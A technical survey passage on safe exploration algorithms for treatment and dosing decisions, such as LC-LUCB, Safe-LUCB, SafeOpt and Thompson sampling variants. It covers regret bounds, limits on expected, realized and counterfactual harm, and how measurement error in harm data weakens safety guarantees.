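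Suppose standard care has benefit 0.5 and harm 0.1, and the limit on harm is 0.3. A well-studied older drug has benefit 0.8 and is certified as safe. A new drug at full dose has benefit 0.9 and harm of exactly 0.3, but only a treatment a quarter of the way from standard care to the full dose has been certified so far. The true benefit of this partial dose is 0.6. If the uncertainty is 0.15, its highest plausible benefit is 0.75, so an algorithm with $\alpha_r = 1$ would prefer the older drug. If data on the older drug provide no information about the new one, the partial dose will never look better than it does now. Each later patient then loses 0.1 in benefit compared with the new drug at full dose, and regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

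Pacchiano and colleagues fix this by making the uncertainty count for more. They consider the highest certified dose on the line between standard care and the best safe treatment, as in the example. Its benefit falls short of the best, and the shortfall is large when uncertainty about harm keeps the certified dose low. But the same uncertainty increases the bonus in $\tilde r_t$. Their proof shows that the bonus covers the shortfall whenever

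$$(\tau - c_0)(\alpha_r - 1) \ge (1 + \alpha_c)(1 - r_0).$$

With $\alpha_c = 1$, this gives $\alpha_r = 1 + 2(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$. In the example, $\alpha_r$ is 6, so the partial dose gets a score of $0.6 + 6 \times 0.15 = 1.5$, and the new drug now ranks first. The score can exceed 1, the largest possible benefit, because it is used only to rank the treatments.

Widening the harm set in the same way would add unnecessary protection, leaving fewer treatments that qualify as safe and slowing the policy's learning. Making the set narrower than $\alpha_c = 1$ would invalidate the safety proof.

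### The regret bound

With these settings, the regret of LC-LUCB satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \alpha_r\, \beta_T \sqrt{2Td \log(1 + TL^2/\lambda)} .$$

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound is of order $\big(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\big)\, d\sqrt{T}$. Regret therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of features $d$ and the square root of the number of patients $T$. The per-step limit raises the bound through the ratio $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$, which divides standard care's shortfall from the highest possible benefit by its safety margin. The bound is higher when standard care works less well or does more harm, and halving the safety margin doubles the ratio.

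Pacchiano and colleagues' theorem implies that learning gets harder as this ratio gets larger. They write the opposite in one place, but the rest of their paper is consistent with the theorem. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss in performance that grows as the margin shrinks.

For a trial of ordinary size, the bound guarantees very little. In the example above with two features, $\sigma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.05$, and $S = L = \lambda = 1$, the bound for 1,000 patients is about 3,200, but giving all of them standard care would lose at most 500. The bound drops below the loss from standard care only after about 90,000 patients. Actual regret may be much lower, since bounds of this kind cover the worst case, but the theorem mainly describes how regret grows in the long run.

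Pacchiano and colleagues also ran LC-LUCB on simulated problems. In one set, with ten features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB kept its average harm within the limit and had lower regret than an earlier algorithm based on Thompson sampling. These results were averaged over ten runs. LC-LUCB learned more slowly under the tighter limits. All the simulated problems were linear, as the theorem requires, so they don't test how the algorithm would handle a nonlinear harm function.

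The method extends to several kinds of harm, such as liver and bone marrow damage, by keeping only treatments that stay within every limit. The regret bound has the same form, with the baseline's smallest safety margin replacing $\tau - c_0$.

### A dosing example

Suppose a drug's mean harm is $\mu$ times the dose, the limit on mean harm is 0.3, and each patient's harm score lies between 0 and 1. The true $\mu$ is 0.4, so the highest safe dose is 0.75. The clinicians know only that $\mu$ is at most 1, so they can start at a dose of 0.3, which is safe even if $\mu$ is 1.

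After treating patients with doses $q_1, \dots, q_n$, they estimate $\mu$ by least squares and add a margin for error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a one-sided 95% upper bound on $\mu$ is

$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \sum_i q_i^2}} .$$

This example assumes that the estimate equals the true value, 0.4. To certify a dose of 0.5, the upper bound must fall to 0.6, because $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. This takes about 416 patients at a dose of 0.3. To certify 0.6, the bound must fall to 0.5, which takes about 450 more patients at a dose of 0.5. The second increase requires twice the precision and so four times as much information in total, but each patient at 0.5 provides 2.8 times as much information as a patient at 0.3. Certifying 0.7 would take about 4,680 more patients at 0.6. No finite number of patients can certify 0.75, since its harm is exactly at the limit and any margin for error puts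 it over.

This caution reduces the benefit to early patients. Their expected harm is 0.12, well below the limit. If benefit is proportional to dose, they get 40% of what the highest safe dose would give them.

Raising the dose gradually is faster. If each patient gets the highest dose that the same formula allows at that point, the dose starts to rise after about 46 patients. It reaches 0.5 after about 230 and 0.6 after about 590, compared with 866 in the two-stage plan. LC-LUCB would raise the dose this way as long as it remains plausible that a higher dose does more good.

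However, the formula is valid only for a single check at a time fixed in advance, and the gradual plan checks after every patient. With the radius $\beta_t$ from LC-LUCB, which is valid at every step, certifying a dose of 0.5 takes about 1,900 patients treated at 0.3, or about 1,000 if the dose rises gradually. These figures assume $\sigma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and doses of at most 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, certifying from 0.3 takes about 1,200 patients instead of 1,900. Clinicians have no obvious way to choose this technical constant, but it can change the number of patients a trial needs by hundreds.

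The leukaemia trial described earlier ended after 18 patients, when a policy following even the weaker, single-check formula would still have been at its starting dose. This is mainly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores between 0 and 1. The number of patients needed grows with the square of the noise, so if the clinicians knew that $\sigma$ was 0.1 rather than 0.5, the first dose increase would require about 17 patients instead of 416. A more precise measure of harm can therefore reduce the number of patients needed far more than a better algorithm can.

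### Earlier and later methods

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) introduced Safe-LUCB, the first algorithm with a regret bound for this kind of limit. For a fixed number of steps, Safe-LUCB chooses at random among treatments that are safe under the worst weights the clinicians think possible, like the dose of 0.3 in the example. Then it builds a certified safe set and picks the most promising treatment from it, much as LC-LUCB does but without exaggerating possible benefit.

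If the random phase lasts for $T'$ patients, their total loss of benefit is proportional to $T'$. Afterwards the policy's estimate of where the limit lies is off by about $1/\sqrt{T'}$, and each remaining patient loses about that much benefit. The total loss over $T$ patients, $T' + T/\sqrt{T'}$, grows most slowly when $T'$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$, and regret then also grows as $T^{2/3}$. For a million patients, ignoring constants, regret is 10,000, compared with 1,000 under a bound that grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

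Amani and colleagues prove a rate close to $\sqrt{T}$ if the best safe treatment has harm clearly below the limit and the designers know by how much. The random phase can then be short, because it only has to last until the best treatment is certified. Drug doses will often be harder, because when both benefit and harm rise with the dose, the best safe dose lies exactly on the limit, as 0.75 does in the example.

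Safe-LUCB also has to compute harm from the benefit weights, because it never observes harm, and the designers must know the matrix for this calculation beforehand. LC-LUCB learns harm from a separate signal. Safe-LUCB's approach may suit a power grid, one of the applications Amani and colleagues have in mind, but few drugs have side effects that anyone could calculate from their benefits.

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm explores by adding a small amount of a randomly chosen treatment to one it already classes as safe. The amount is small enough that the mixture stays within the limit whatever effect the random treatment has. In their simulation, the baseline had a benefit of 2.24, the policy had to stay above 80% of that, and the mixture could contain up to 22.4% of the random treatment. Over 250 simulated runs, their algorithm never broke the limit, whereas the conservative bandit of Kazerouni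 and colleagues broke it early on. Their algorithm had higher regret at first, but its regret grew more slowly as the certified safe set expanded. In the long run, its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

Khezeli and Bitar's limit is a floor on benefit, which is easier to learn under than a ceiling on harm. The treatment with the highest benefit is always above the floor, so a policy that learns enough will certify it as safe. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, used this to show that a policy needs to fall back on the baseline only about $\log T$ times in $T$ steps, where Khezeli and Bitar had proved a bound of about $\sqrt{T}$. Moradipari et al. point out that under a ceiling on harm, the best treatment may not be certified as safe at a given step.

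More recent work applies the same idea to several learners at once. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), each member of a network computes its own certified safe set. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) starts with safe exploration on several related tasks, then chooses treatments using estimates learned jointly from those tasks. Hospitals that each see few patients might benefit from sharing data in these ways.

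*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, which assumes that similar treatments have similar effects but does not need harm to be linear. A Gaussian process expresses this assumption as a probability distribution over smooth functions, which narrows near the treatments that patients have already received. SafeOpt certifies a new treatment if it is close enough to one that is safely within the limit. For example, suppose that harm at a dose of 0.3 is at most 0.15 and that harm can rise by at most 1 for each unit of dose. Every dose up to 0.45 then has harm of at most 0.3. Among the treatments that might be the best or might enlarge the certified safe set, SafeOpt tests the one it is least certain about.

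Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt gets close to the best treatment it can reach without leaving the certified safe set. Amani and colleagues note that this guarantee is weaker than a regret bound because it doesn't limit how much benefit patients lose while the algorithm learns. SafeOpt also depends on the assumed steepness of harm, and it may certify an unsafe dose if clinicians assume that harm is less steep than it really is. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* describes this assumption as an additional critical setting that most such methods need, and notes that most of them work only on a fixed grid of options.

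Thompson sampling, the method behind the Oralytics app, can also stay within a limit at every step. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) add random noise to the estimates of both benefit and harm, then find the treatment that would be best if the noisy estimates were true. This treatment may be unsafe, so one version of their algorithm, S-COLTS, mixes in more of a known safe treatment until the mixture is certified as safe. With high probability, S-COLTS never breaks the limit.

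Its regret bound contains nearly the same ratio as LC-LUCB's but is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. However, each step is much faster to compute when there are many features. Gangrade and Saligrama observe that the ratio appears in every known regret bound for methods that never break the limit, and describe it as a consequence of always being safe. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a version of the problem for quantum algorithms, and its bound still contains the ratio.

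Two other versions, E-COLTS and R-COLTS, don't need a known safe treatment, but they guarantee only that the total excess over the limit grows roughly as $\sqrt{d^3 T}$. Safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones in this total, so the guarantee is stricter than a harm budget. Some patients, most likely the early ones, may still get treatments well above the limit, because no treatment is known to be safe at the start.

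### When the assumptions fail in a clinic

Some of the assumptions behind LC-LUCB affect only how fast it learns. The regret bound requires that every mixture between standard care and any other treatment be available. Doses of an infusion can meet this requirement, but a choice between surgery and no surgery cannot. If a tablet comes only in strengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the policy in the dosing example cannot raise the dose gradually and has to wait at each strength until it can certify the next one. If the treatments are unrelated, it may never learn about the alternatives. The limit holds in all these cases, but patients may go without a better treatment. The same is true if the designers misjudge the scale of benefit, since the harm calculation does not use it.

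Safety also requires that the baseline have the same known harm $c_0$ for every patient. In practice, standard care may be safe for most patients but dangerous for someone with kidney failure, which leaves the algorithm no safe fallback for that person. An error in $c_0$ also affects the estimates for all treatments that resemble the baseline, because the algorithm subtracts the known part of the harm before fitting the rest.

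If clinicians know that standard care is safe but not by what margin, Pacchiano and colleagues let the policy give only standard care until it has measured the margin. S-COLTS does the same. The number of patients needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.02 requires about 100 times as many patients as a margin of 0.2.

The upper bound $S$ on the weights protects patients before there are any data. If the clinicians in the dosing example believe that $\mu$ is at most 1 but it is 1.5, the first dose of 0.3 has an expected harm of 0.45. No statistical method can detect this error before the first patient has taken the drug.

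The confidence sets require that the noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, and that its extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Scores between 0 and 1 always meet the second condition with $\sigma = 0.5$. Measurements without an upper limit, such as liver enzymes or days in hospital, may not meet it for any reasonable $\sigma$. If the designers set $\sigma$ at 0.1 when the true value is 0.3, the part of the margin that allows for noise is a third of what it should be.

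The mean-zero condition is likely to fail when the policy treats the same person repeatedly. A patient who is more sensitive than their recorded features suggest will have more harm than predicted at every step. The algorithm treats these errors as random and independent, although they share a cause. If it pools this patient's data with data from many others, it may keep giving a dose that is safe for the average patient with those features but not for this one. The condition also fails if patients underreport their side effects, because the recorded harm is then too low on average.

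The weights must also stay constant. If bacteria become resistant, or the hospital starts admitting older patients whose frailty the features do not record, last year's results narrow the confidence set around values that no longer apply. LC-LUCB never discards old data, so its estimates can take a long time to adjust.

The assumption that harm is linear in the features is the hardest to defend. Suppose that in the dosing example harm actually rises with the cube of the dose. A dose of 0.3 could still have harm of 0.12, but a dose of 0.5 would then have harm of about 0.56, nearly twice the limit. The patients at 0.3 would still produce an estimate of 0.4 for $\mu$, so the policy would still certify 0.5. Treating more patients at 0.3 would make that estimate more precise without showing that the linear model is wrong. The error would appear only when the first patients received higher doses.

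Raising the dose gradually offers some protection, because harm would begin to exceed the prediction at doses only slightly above 0.3, where it is still within the limit. But LC-LUCB does not test whether a straight line fits, and the many earlier results at low doses would keep its estimate of harm low. Designers could add the square and cube of the dose as features, but this would widen the confidence sets and require more patients before each increase. Pacchiano and colleagues have a version for general nonlinear functions, but it limits only the harm averaged over the policy's random choice of treatment, as does the 2021 algorithm that Chen and colleagues criticized.

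## Does a limit on expected harm protect each patient?

A limit on expected harm does not protect each patient, because it applies to the average over patients with the same features. If individual harm is spread evenly around that average, a treatment whose expected harm is exactly at the limit will harm half of its patients by more than the limit. This is common, because the best safe dose of a drug often lies exactly on the limit.

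In the dosing example from the previous section, expected harm was 0.4 times the dose and the limit was 0.3, so the highest safe dose was 0.75. Now suppose individual harm at full dose is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the standard deviation is proportional to the dose.

| Dose | Expected harm | Patients with harm above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.1% |
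| 0.5 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 31% |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 50% |

All four doses meet the limit of 0.3 on expected harm. At a dose of 0.75, however, about one patient in 44 has harm above 0.6, twice the limit. Because LC-LUCB raises the dose over time, harm exceeds 0.3 far more often in later patients than in early ones.

Some of the spread in harm comes from traits that the features leave out. If a genetic test identifies patients who tolerate the drug badly, adding its result to the features makes part of that spread predictable. The expected harm then rises for those patients, and the limit lowers their dose. A limit on expected harm therefore protects individual patients less well when the features omit traits that affect their risk.

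### A limit on realized harm

Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the harm that actually occurs. In their model, the policy chooses a dose $a_t$ between 0 and 1, and harm is

$$C_t = g(a_t)\,\big(m(x_t) + \xi_t\big).$$

The known function $g$ rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at full dose, and $m(x_t)$ is the expected harm of a full dose for this patient. In the linear version, $m$ is a weighted sum of the patient's features, with unknown weights. Because $g$ also multiplies the noise $\xi_t$, a higher dose increases both the mean and the spread of harm.

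The chance that the noise exceeds any value $u$ is at most $\exp(-u^2/2\kappa^2)$, where $\kappa$ is a known constant. Setting this expression equal to $\delta$ and solving for $u$ gives the buffer $\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$. The noise stays below the buffer with probability at least $1-\delta$, so harm stays within $\tau$ with at least that probability if

$$g(a_t)\left(m(x_t) + \kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau .$$

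Since $m$ is unknown, the algorithm uses $\tilde m_t(x_t)$, the highest value that its confidence set allows. As long as the denominator below is positive, the highest permitted dose is

$$a_t^{\max} = g^{-1}\!\left(\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\tau}{\tilde m_t(x_t) + \kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}\right\}\right).$$

The patient gets this dose if the drug could plausibly help them, and no drug otherwise.

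In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.2. With $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is 3.03, so the buffer is $0.2 \times 3.03 = 0.61$. Even if $m$ were known to be 0.4, the algorithm would cap the dose at $0.3/(0.4+0.61) = 0.30$, which was only the starting dose under the limit on expected harm.

The extra caution for $\delta'$, the risk of error in the estimate of $m$, shrinks as data accumulate, but the buffer stays the same size because clinicians cannot predict the next patient's noise from past data. If they initially know only that $m$ is at most 1, the first dose is 0.19. Learning can raise the dose towards 0.30, but the remaining gap to 0.75 is permanent. This loss does not count as regret, because regret is measured only against safe doses. The regret bound of Dragazis and Pacchiano grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$ and does not contain $\delta$.

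The buffer is often larger than necessary. If the noise is normal, a buffer of 2.33 standard deviations keeps 99% of patients within the limit, which would allow a dose of 0.35. At a dose of 0.30, only about 0.1% of patients exceed the limit, although $\delta$ permits 1%. The buffer is larger because it has to cover every noise distribution that satisfies the tail bound.

For a harm that either happens or does not, such as a seizure, a realized-harm limit requires only that its probability be at most $\delta$. This is the same as limiting expected harm to $\delta$. The distinction between the two limits matters for graded harms, such as low blood counts.

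Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that limits only expected harm, using ten values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1. Their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of steps at every value. The other exceeded it in 13.2 to 23.9% of steps, which confirms the model's prediction that limiting only expected harm leaves many breaches. Dragazis and Pacchiano do not state the $\delta$ or the data set behind these figures, so it is unclear how far 0.02% is below the permitted rate.

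The paper's only real data come from NASA tests of lithium-ion batteries, where electric current stands in for the dose, voltage change for the benefit and temperature for the harm. The paper fits a linear model to about half of the data and treats that model as the truth when testing the algorithm on the rest. Harm therefore followed the model by construction, so the test could not show whether the model is realistic. The paper leaves a thorough study of clinical dosing to future work.

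### Two assumptions about low doses

In this model, a dose of zero causes no harm, so the algorithm can always withhold the drug and does not need a baseline treatment that clinicians already know to be safe. But withholding treatment can harm patients, as when a person with type 1 diabetes gets no insulin.

Designers could make the assumption true by counting only side effects as harm. The limit would then exclude damage from the disease, so a policy could keep a very sick patient on a useless dose without exceeding it.

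If the harm signal includes damage from the disease, the algorithm may change the dose in the wrong direction. Suppose the untreated disease causes harm of 0.5. A full dose removes this harm but adds side effects of 0.2, and both effects are proportional to the dose. Total harm is then $0.5 - 0.3a$, so only doses of at least 0.67 meet a limit of 0.3. At a dose of 0.1, harm is 0.47, and the algorithm attributes all of it to the drug. With $g(a) = a$, it estimates that a full dose would cause harm of $0.47/0.1 = 4.7$. It therefore lowers the dose, which makes the patient worse.

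The other assumption is that the noise shrinks with the dose. To learn about $m$, the algorithm divides each patient's harm by $g(a_t)$, which gives $m(x_t) + \xi_t$ whatever the dose was. A patient on 1% of the full dose then provides as much information as one on the full dose. In practice, low doses usually provide much less information, because symptoms such as headache and fatigue also vary in people who take no drug, and measurements contain errors at every dose. If this background variation has standard deviation $s$, dividing by $g(a_t)$ increases it to $s/g(a_t)$. At a tenth of the full effect, it is ten times as large, so the same precision requires 100 times as many patients.

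Background variation also undermines the safety guarantee. If this variation has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, a patient on no drug has about a 7% chance of exceeding a limit of 0.3. Lowering the dose cannot reduce that chance to 1%, yet the algorithm treats a dose of zero as certain to be safe. A more realistic model would include a noise term that does not depend on the dose and a separate buffer for it. Dragazis and Pacchiano list more general forms of noise as an open problem.

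### From one patient to a whole trial

The guarantee on realized harm covers one patient at a time. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 200 independent patients, the probability of at least one breach can be as high as

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87,$$

and the expected number of breaches is two. To keep the probability of any breach to 5%, designers can divide it among the patients, as in the Oralytics example, which leaves each patient a risk of $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. The failure risk $\delta'$ comes on top of this, but only once, because the confidence set covers all steps together.

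Protecting the whole trial raises the factor $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$ from 3.0 to 4.1, which lowers the dose cap in the example by about a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25. Even with 20,000 patients, the factor would be only 5.1.

The sacrifice is this small only if the assumption about extreme noise holds, which the trial cannot check. An event with a probability of 0.00025 happens once in 4,000 patients on average, so 200 patients provide almost no information about it. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a severe allergic reaction to any amount of the drug. The chance of at least one such reaction among 200 patients is 18%, and lowering the dose doesn't reduce that chance unless the dose is zero.

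Clinicians may also care more about the size of a breach than about whether one occurs. They may accept two patients slightly above the limit but not one patient far above it, whereas the constraint counts every breach equally. Designers could add a second limit at a higher level of harm with a much smaller $\delta$.

### Harm compared with another treatment

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for what would have happened under a different treatment. A patient's harm may be below $\tau$ even though another treatment would have been better, and a very ill patient's harm may exceed $\tau$ even though every alternative would have been worse. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) therefore defines a treatment as harmful to a patient if the outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference treatment.

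They illustrate this with four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but each time it leaves two of the four worse off than medication would have. If all four have surgery first and medication second, the total is 29. The second decision then harms nobody, because harm is measured against medication, so the average harm rate falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

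The example works because it lists every patient's outcome under both treatments. In reality, nobody sees how a patient who had surgery would have done on medication. A randomized trial shows how many people do well on each treatment, but not whether the same people would do well on both.

Suppose 60% of patients do well on a new drug and 50% on standard care. The drug may help 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it may help 50% and harm 40%. A trial could not distinguish these two cases, however large it was. *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes the general point that even experimental data can only put bounds on the share of patients harmed, and that many people can be worse off even when the average effect is zero. In a ten-person example in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), treating everyone harms five. The same paper notes that a patient's outcome under the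 treatment they did not receive may depend on chance, so analysts have to assume it has a fixed value to learn it for an individual.

Patient features can narrow the bounds. Suppose the patients in the 60% and 50% example belong to two groups of equal size. In the first, everyone does well on the new drug and 40% do well on standard care. In the second, 20% do well on the new drug and 60% on standard care. The drug harms nobody in the first group and between 40% and 60% of the second. The overall share harmed is therefore between 20% and 30%, compared with 0 to 40% without the group data. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, dividing patients into at most four groups can give the tightest possible bounds.

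### What replaces the missing observation

Li and colleagues need a single harm rate, so they add two assumptions. The first is that the recorded features include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This is doubtful for old hospital records, but an online policy can satisfy it by using only recorded information to choose treatments.

The second assumption concerns how a patient's outcomes under two treatments go together. Li and colleagues describe this with a copula, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. In the normal case, it needs only a correlation $\rho$, and the share of patients with features $x$ whom treatment $a$ harms compared with $a'$ is

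$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the mean outcome, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ are the standard deviations under the two treatments, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a treatment improves the mean outcome by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 36% if $\rho = 0$, 31% if $\rho = 0.5$, 13% if $\rho = 0.9$ and zero if $\rho = 1$.

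Data cannot determine the correct value of $\rho$, because nobody observes both outcomes in the same patient. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range of values. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) reports that other analysts restrict the unknown relationship through odds ratios or limits on how far the outcomes may depart from independence. Any safety guarantee then depends on the chosen restriction being correct.

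Li and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the estimated harm rate, from each recorded outcome and learns a policy from the adjusted records. They prove that this is equivalent to maximizing the outcome under a suitable cap on total discounted harm. Because the cap applies to the total, a single decision may still carry a high risk if its expected benefit is large enough. The algorithm learns only from stored data, so it does not address exploration on patients.

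They tested it on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of records and four possible drug combinations. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome score of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. With $\beta$ at 5 or 7, the harm-aware policies scored between 4.90 and 5.25, with harm rates between 6.5% and 11.3%. The treatments recorded in the data did worse on both measures, with a score of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

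All these harm rates are estimates from the copula formula. The results table lists the same 26.8% rate for the harm-unaware policy at $\rho = 0$, 0.5 and 1, although the formula generally gives a different rate for each. The table therefore does not show how much the advantage of the harm-aware policies depends on $\rho$.

### Learning online against unseen standard care

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) study learning while treating patients. They require each patient's outcome to be no more than a tolerance $\omega$ below what standard care would have given. They observe the outcome of the new treatment, so they only need an upper bound on each patient's unobserved standard-care outcome, which they obtain without a copula.

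The bound comes from conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set a margin for new predictions. The designers fit a model that predicts outcomes under standard care, then measure its errors on a separate calibration set of patients who also received standard care. If actual outcomes exceeded the predictions by less than 8 points in 99% of cases, they add about 8 points to the prediction for a new patient. The unseen outcome lies below this bound with probability $1-\epsilon$, whatever the distribution of the noise. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, a finite bound requires at least 99 equally weighted calibration patients.

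The guarantee requires the new patients to resemble the calibration patients. If the trial moves to a hospital with older patients, the designers have to give more weight to older people in the calibration set, and wrong weights can invalidate the bound. The probability $1-\epsilon$ is also an average over patients, so the bound may fail more often in a group whose outcomes are hard to predict.

The algorithm builds on SafeOpt and counts a violation when a patient's outcome falls more than $\omega$ below the bound. After too many violations, it treats later patients more cautiously. Avery and colleagues describe a blood pressure drug trial whose designers accept a violation rate of 1% over all steps. In a trial with 200 patients, this permits two violations, which could affect two patients in a row.

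They nevertheless claim in their main theorem that the requirement holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step, where $\alpha$ is the accepted violation rate. The proof relies on an earlier result that limits only the share of violations over the whole run. If the first two of 200 patients were certain to suffer a violation and the rest were safe, the share would be 1%, but the theorem would be false for those two. The proof therefore supports a limit on the overall share of violations but does not establish one at each step.

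Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, film ratings and synthetic data, with $\alpha = 0.1$. Violations stayed below the permitted rate, and most of the violations the algorithm counted were false alarms caused by the cautious bound. When the tolerance was small, the algorithm often fell back on standard care. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most medical uses.

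### Should a policy limit counterfactual harm at all?

Some statisticians reject counterfactual harm as a basis for choosing treatments. Counterfactual harm exists if there is any chance that the treatment kills somebody who would otherwise have lived, even if it saves many more people with the same features. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) contrasts this with interventionist harm, which exists when more people in some group with the same features are expected to die with treatment than without it.

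*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) argues that the counterfactual definition can also produce circular rankings. Suppose three types of patient are equally common. The first does best on treatment A, then B, then C. For the second the order is B, C, A, and for the third it is C, A, B. Switching everyone from A to B makes two thirds of them worse off, and so does switching from B to C or from C back to A. Whichever treatment the policy picks, another would be better for most patients. If the best, middle and worst outcomes are the same across types, the three treatments have the same average outcome and are equally good in an interventionist comparison.

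A policy can learn interventionist harm from patients who took each treatment, without assumptions about how the same patient would have fared under both. A per-step limit could cap how much a treatment's expected harm exceeds that of standard care for patients with the same features. In the example with 60% and 50% success rates, this limit allows the new drug for everyone as long as the policy cannot distinguish the two groups, even though the drug harms at least a fifth of all patients. Once the features identify the groups, the limit can rule out the drug for the second group, whose success rate is 60% on standard care but 20% on the new drug.

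## What happens when harm is measured with error, late or in part?

The guarantees described so far assume that measurements of harm are correct on average and arrive before the next decision. In clinical records, these measurements are often biased and late, and treating more patients corrects only some of the problems.

| Fault | Example | Do more patients cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A sensor reads sometimes too high, sometimes too low | Yes, when the policy learns an average |
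| Systematic error | Clinicians grade pain too low | No |
| Delay | Kidney damage appears after 15 weeks | No, only longer follow-up does |
| Unrecorded harm | A patient never mentions a side effect | Only if somebody knows how often it happens |

### Random error

Suppose $n$ similar patients get a treatment with expected harm $c$. Their recorded harm varies around $c$ because patients respond differently, with variance $\sigma_p^2$, and because the instrument makes errors, with variance $\sigma_m^2$. If the two are independent, the average of the $n$ records has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2)/n}$. With normal noise, the average plus 1.645 of these standard deviations is a 95% upper bound on expected harm. The policy can certify the treatment once this bound is no higher than $\tau$. If the average happens to equal $c$, that requires

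$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1.645^2\,(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2)}{(\tau - c)^2}.$$

The number of patients required therefore grows in proportion to the noise variance and to the inverse square of the safety margin. If patients vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the margin is 0.1, 11 patients are enough with a perfect instrument. An instrument whose own errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 doubles the variance and raises the number to 22, or to 87 if the margin is 0.05. Taking four independent readings from each patient cuts the variance from instrument error to a quarter of its previous value, which lowers the number at a margin of 0.1 from 22 to 14.

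Averaging doesn't help with a decision that depends on a single reading. An insulin pump must act on its current glucose reading, and data from thousands of earlier patients do not make that reading more accurate.

Random mistakes can also bias a yes-or-no signal. Suppose clinicians miss 10% of toxicities and record a toxicity in 10% of the patients who had none. A treatment with a true toxicity rate of 10% then has a recorded rate of 18%, however many patients take it.

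### Systematic error

If recorded harm is too low by $b$ on average, the policy learns $c - b$ instead of $c$. Sridharan and Yoo, like Pacchiano and colleagues, assume noise with mean zero, so with biased feedback the confidence set closes in on the wrong function. If the model can represent that function, the proof still goes through, but its conclusion is now

$$P\big(c(x_t,a_t) - b \le \tau \ \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

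This guarantee holds for reported harm, but it implies only that patients' expected harm is at most $\tau + b$, and $b$ cannot be determined from the data.

Suppose clinicians record 30% too little harm in the earlier dosing example, where the highest safe dose was 0.75. The policy then estimates harm as 0.28 times the dose instead of 0.4, so even a full dose of 1 appears to be within the limit of 0.3. By the single-check formula, the policy would also certify a dose of 0.5 after treating about 163 patients at 0.3, instead of 416.

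When measurements of harm are biased, more data can make the policy less safe. While the policy has data from only a few patients, its allowance for random error may be larger than the bias and so protect patients by accident. As data accumulate, that allowance shrinks, and the policy moves to doses that are actually above the safety limit.

A limit on harm relative to standard care is less vulnerable to measurement error, because a constant bias cancels when clinicians assess both treatments in the same way. A proportional error still distorts the comparison. If the records contain 70% of all toxicities, a true excess of 10 percentage points appears as 7.

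### Nine patients without a recorded toxicity

If a treatment harms 30% of patients, the chance that none of nine patients is harmed is $0.7^9$, or 4%. Observing no harm in nine patients therefore rules out a harm rate above 30% at 95% confidence.

If each toxicity has only a 70% chance of being recorded, a true rate of 30% gives a recorded rate of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$, and the chance of nine clean reports rises to $0.79^9$, or 12%. The same nine reports are compatible with a true rate as high as about 40%. To rule out 30%, the policy needs 13 clean reports, the smallest $n$ for which $0.79^n \le 0.05$.

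| Share of toxicities recorded | Highest true rate compatible with nine clean reports | Clean reports needed to rule out 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 9 |
| 70% | 40% | 13 |
| 50% | 57% | 19 |
| 30% | 94% | 32 |

More patients help here only because the recording rate is known. If that rate could be anything above zero, no number of reports with no recorded harm would rule out a true harm rate of 30%.

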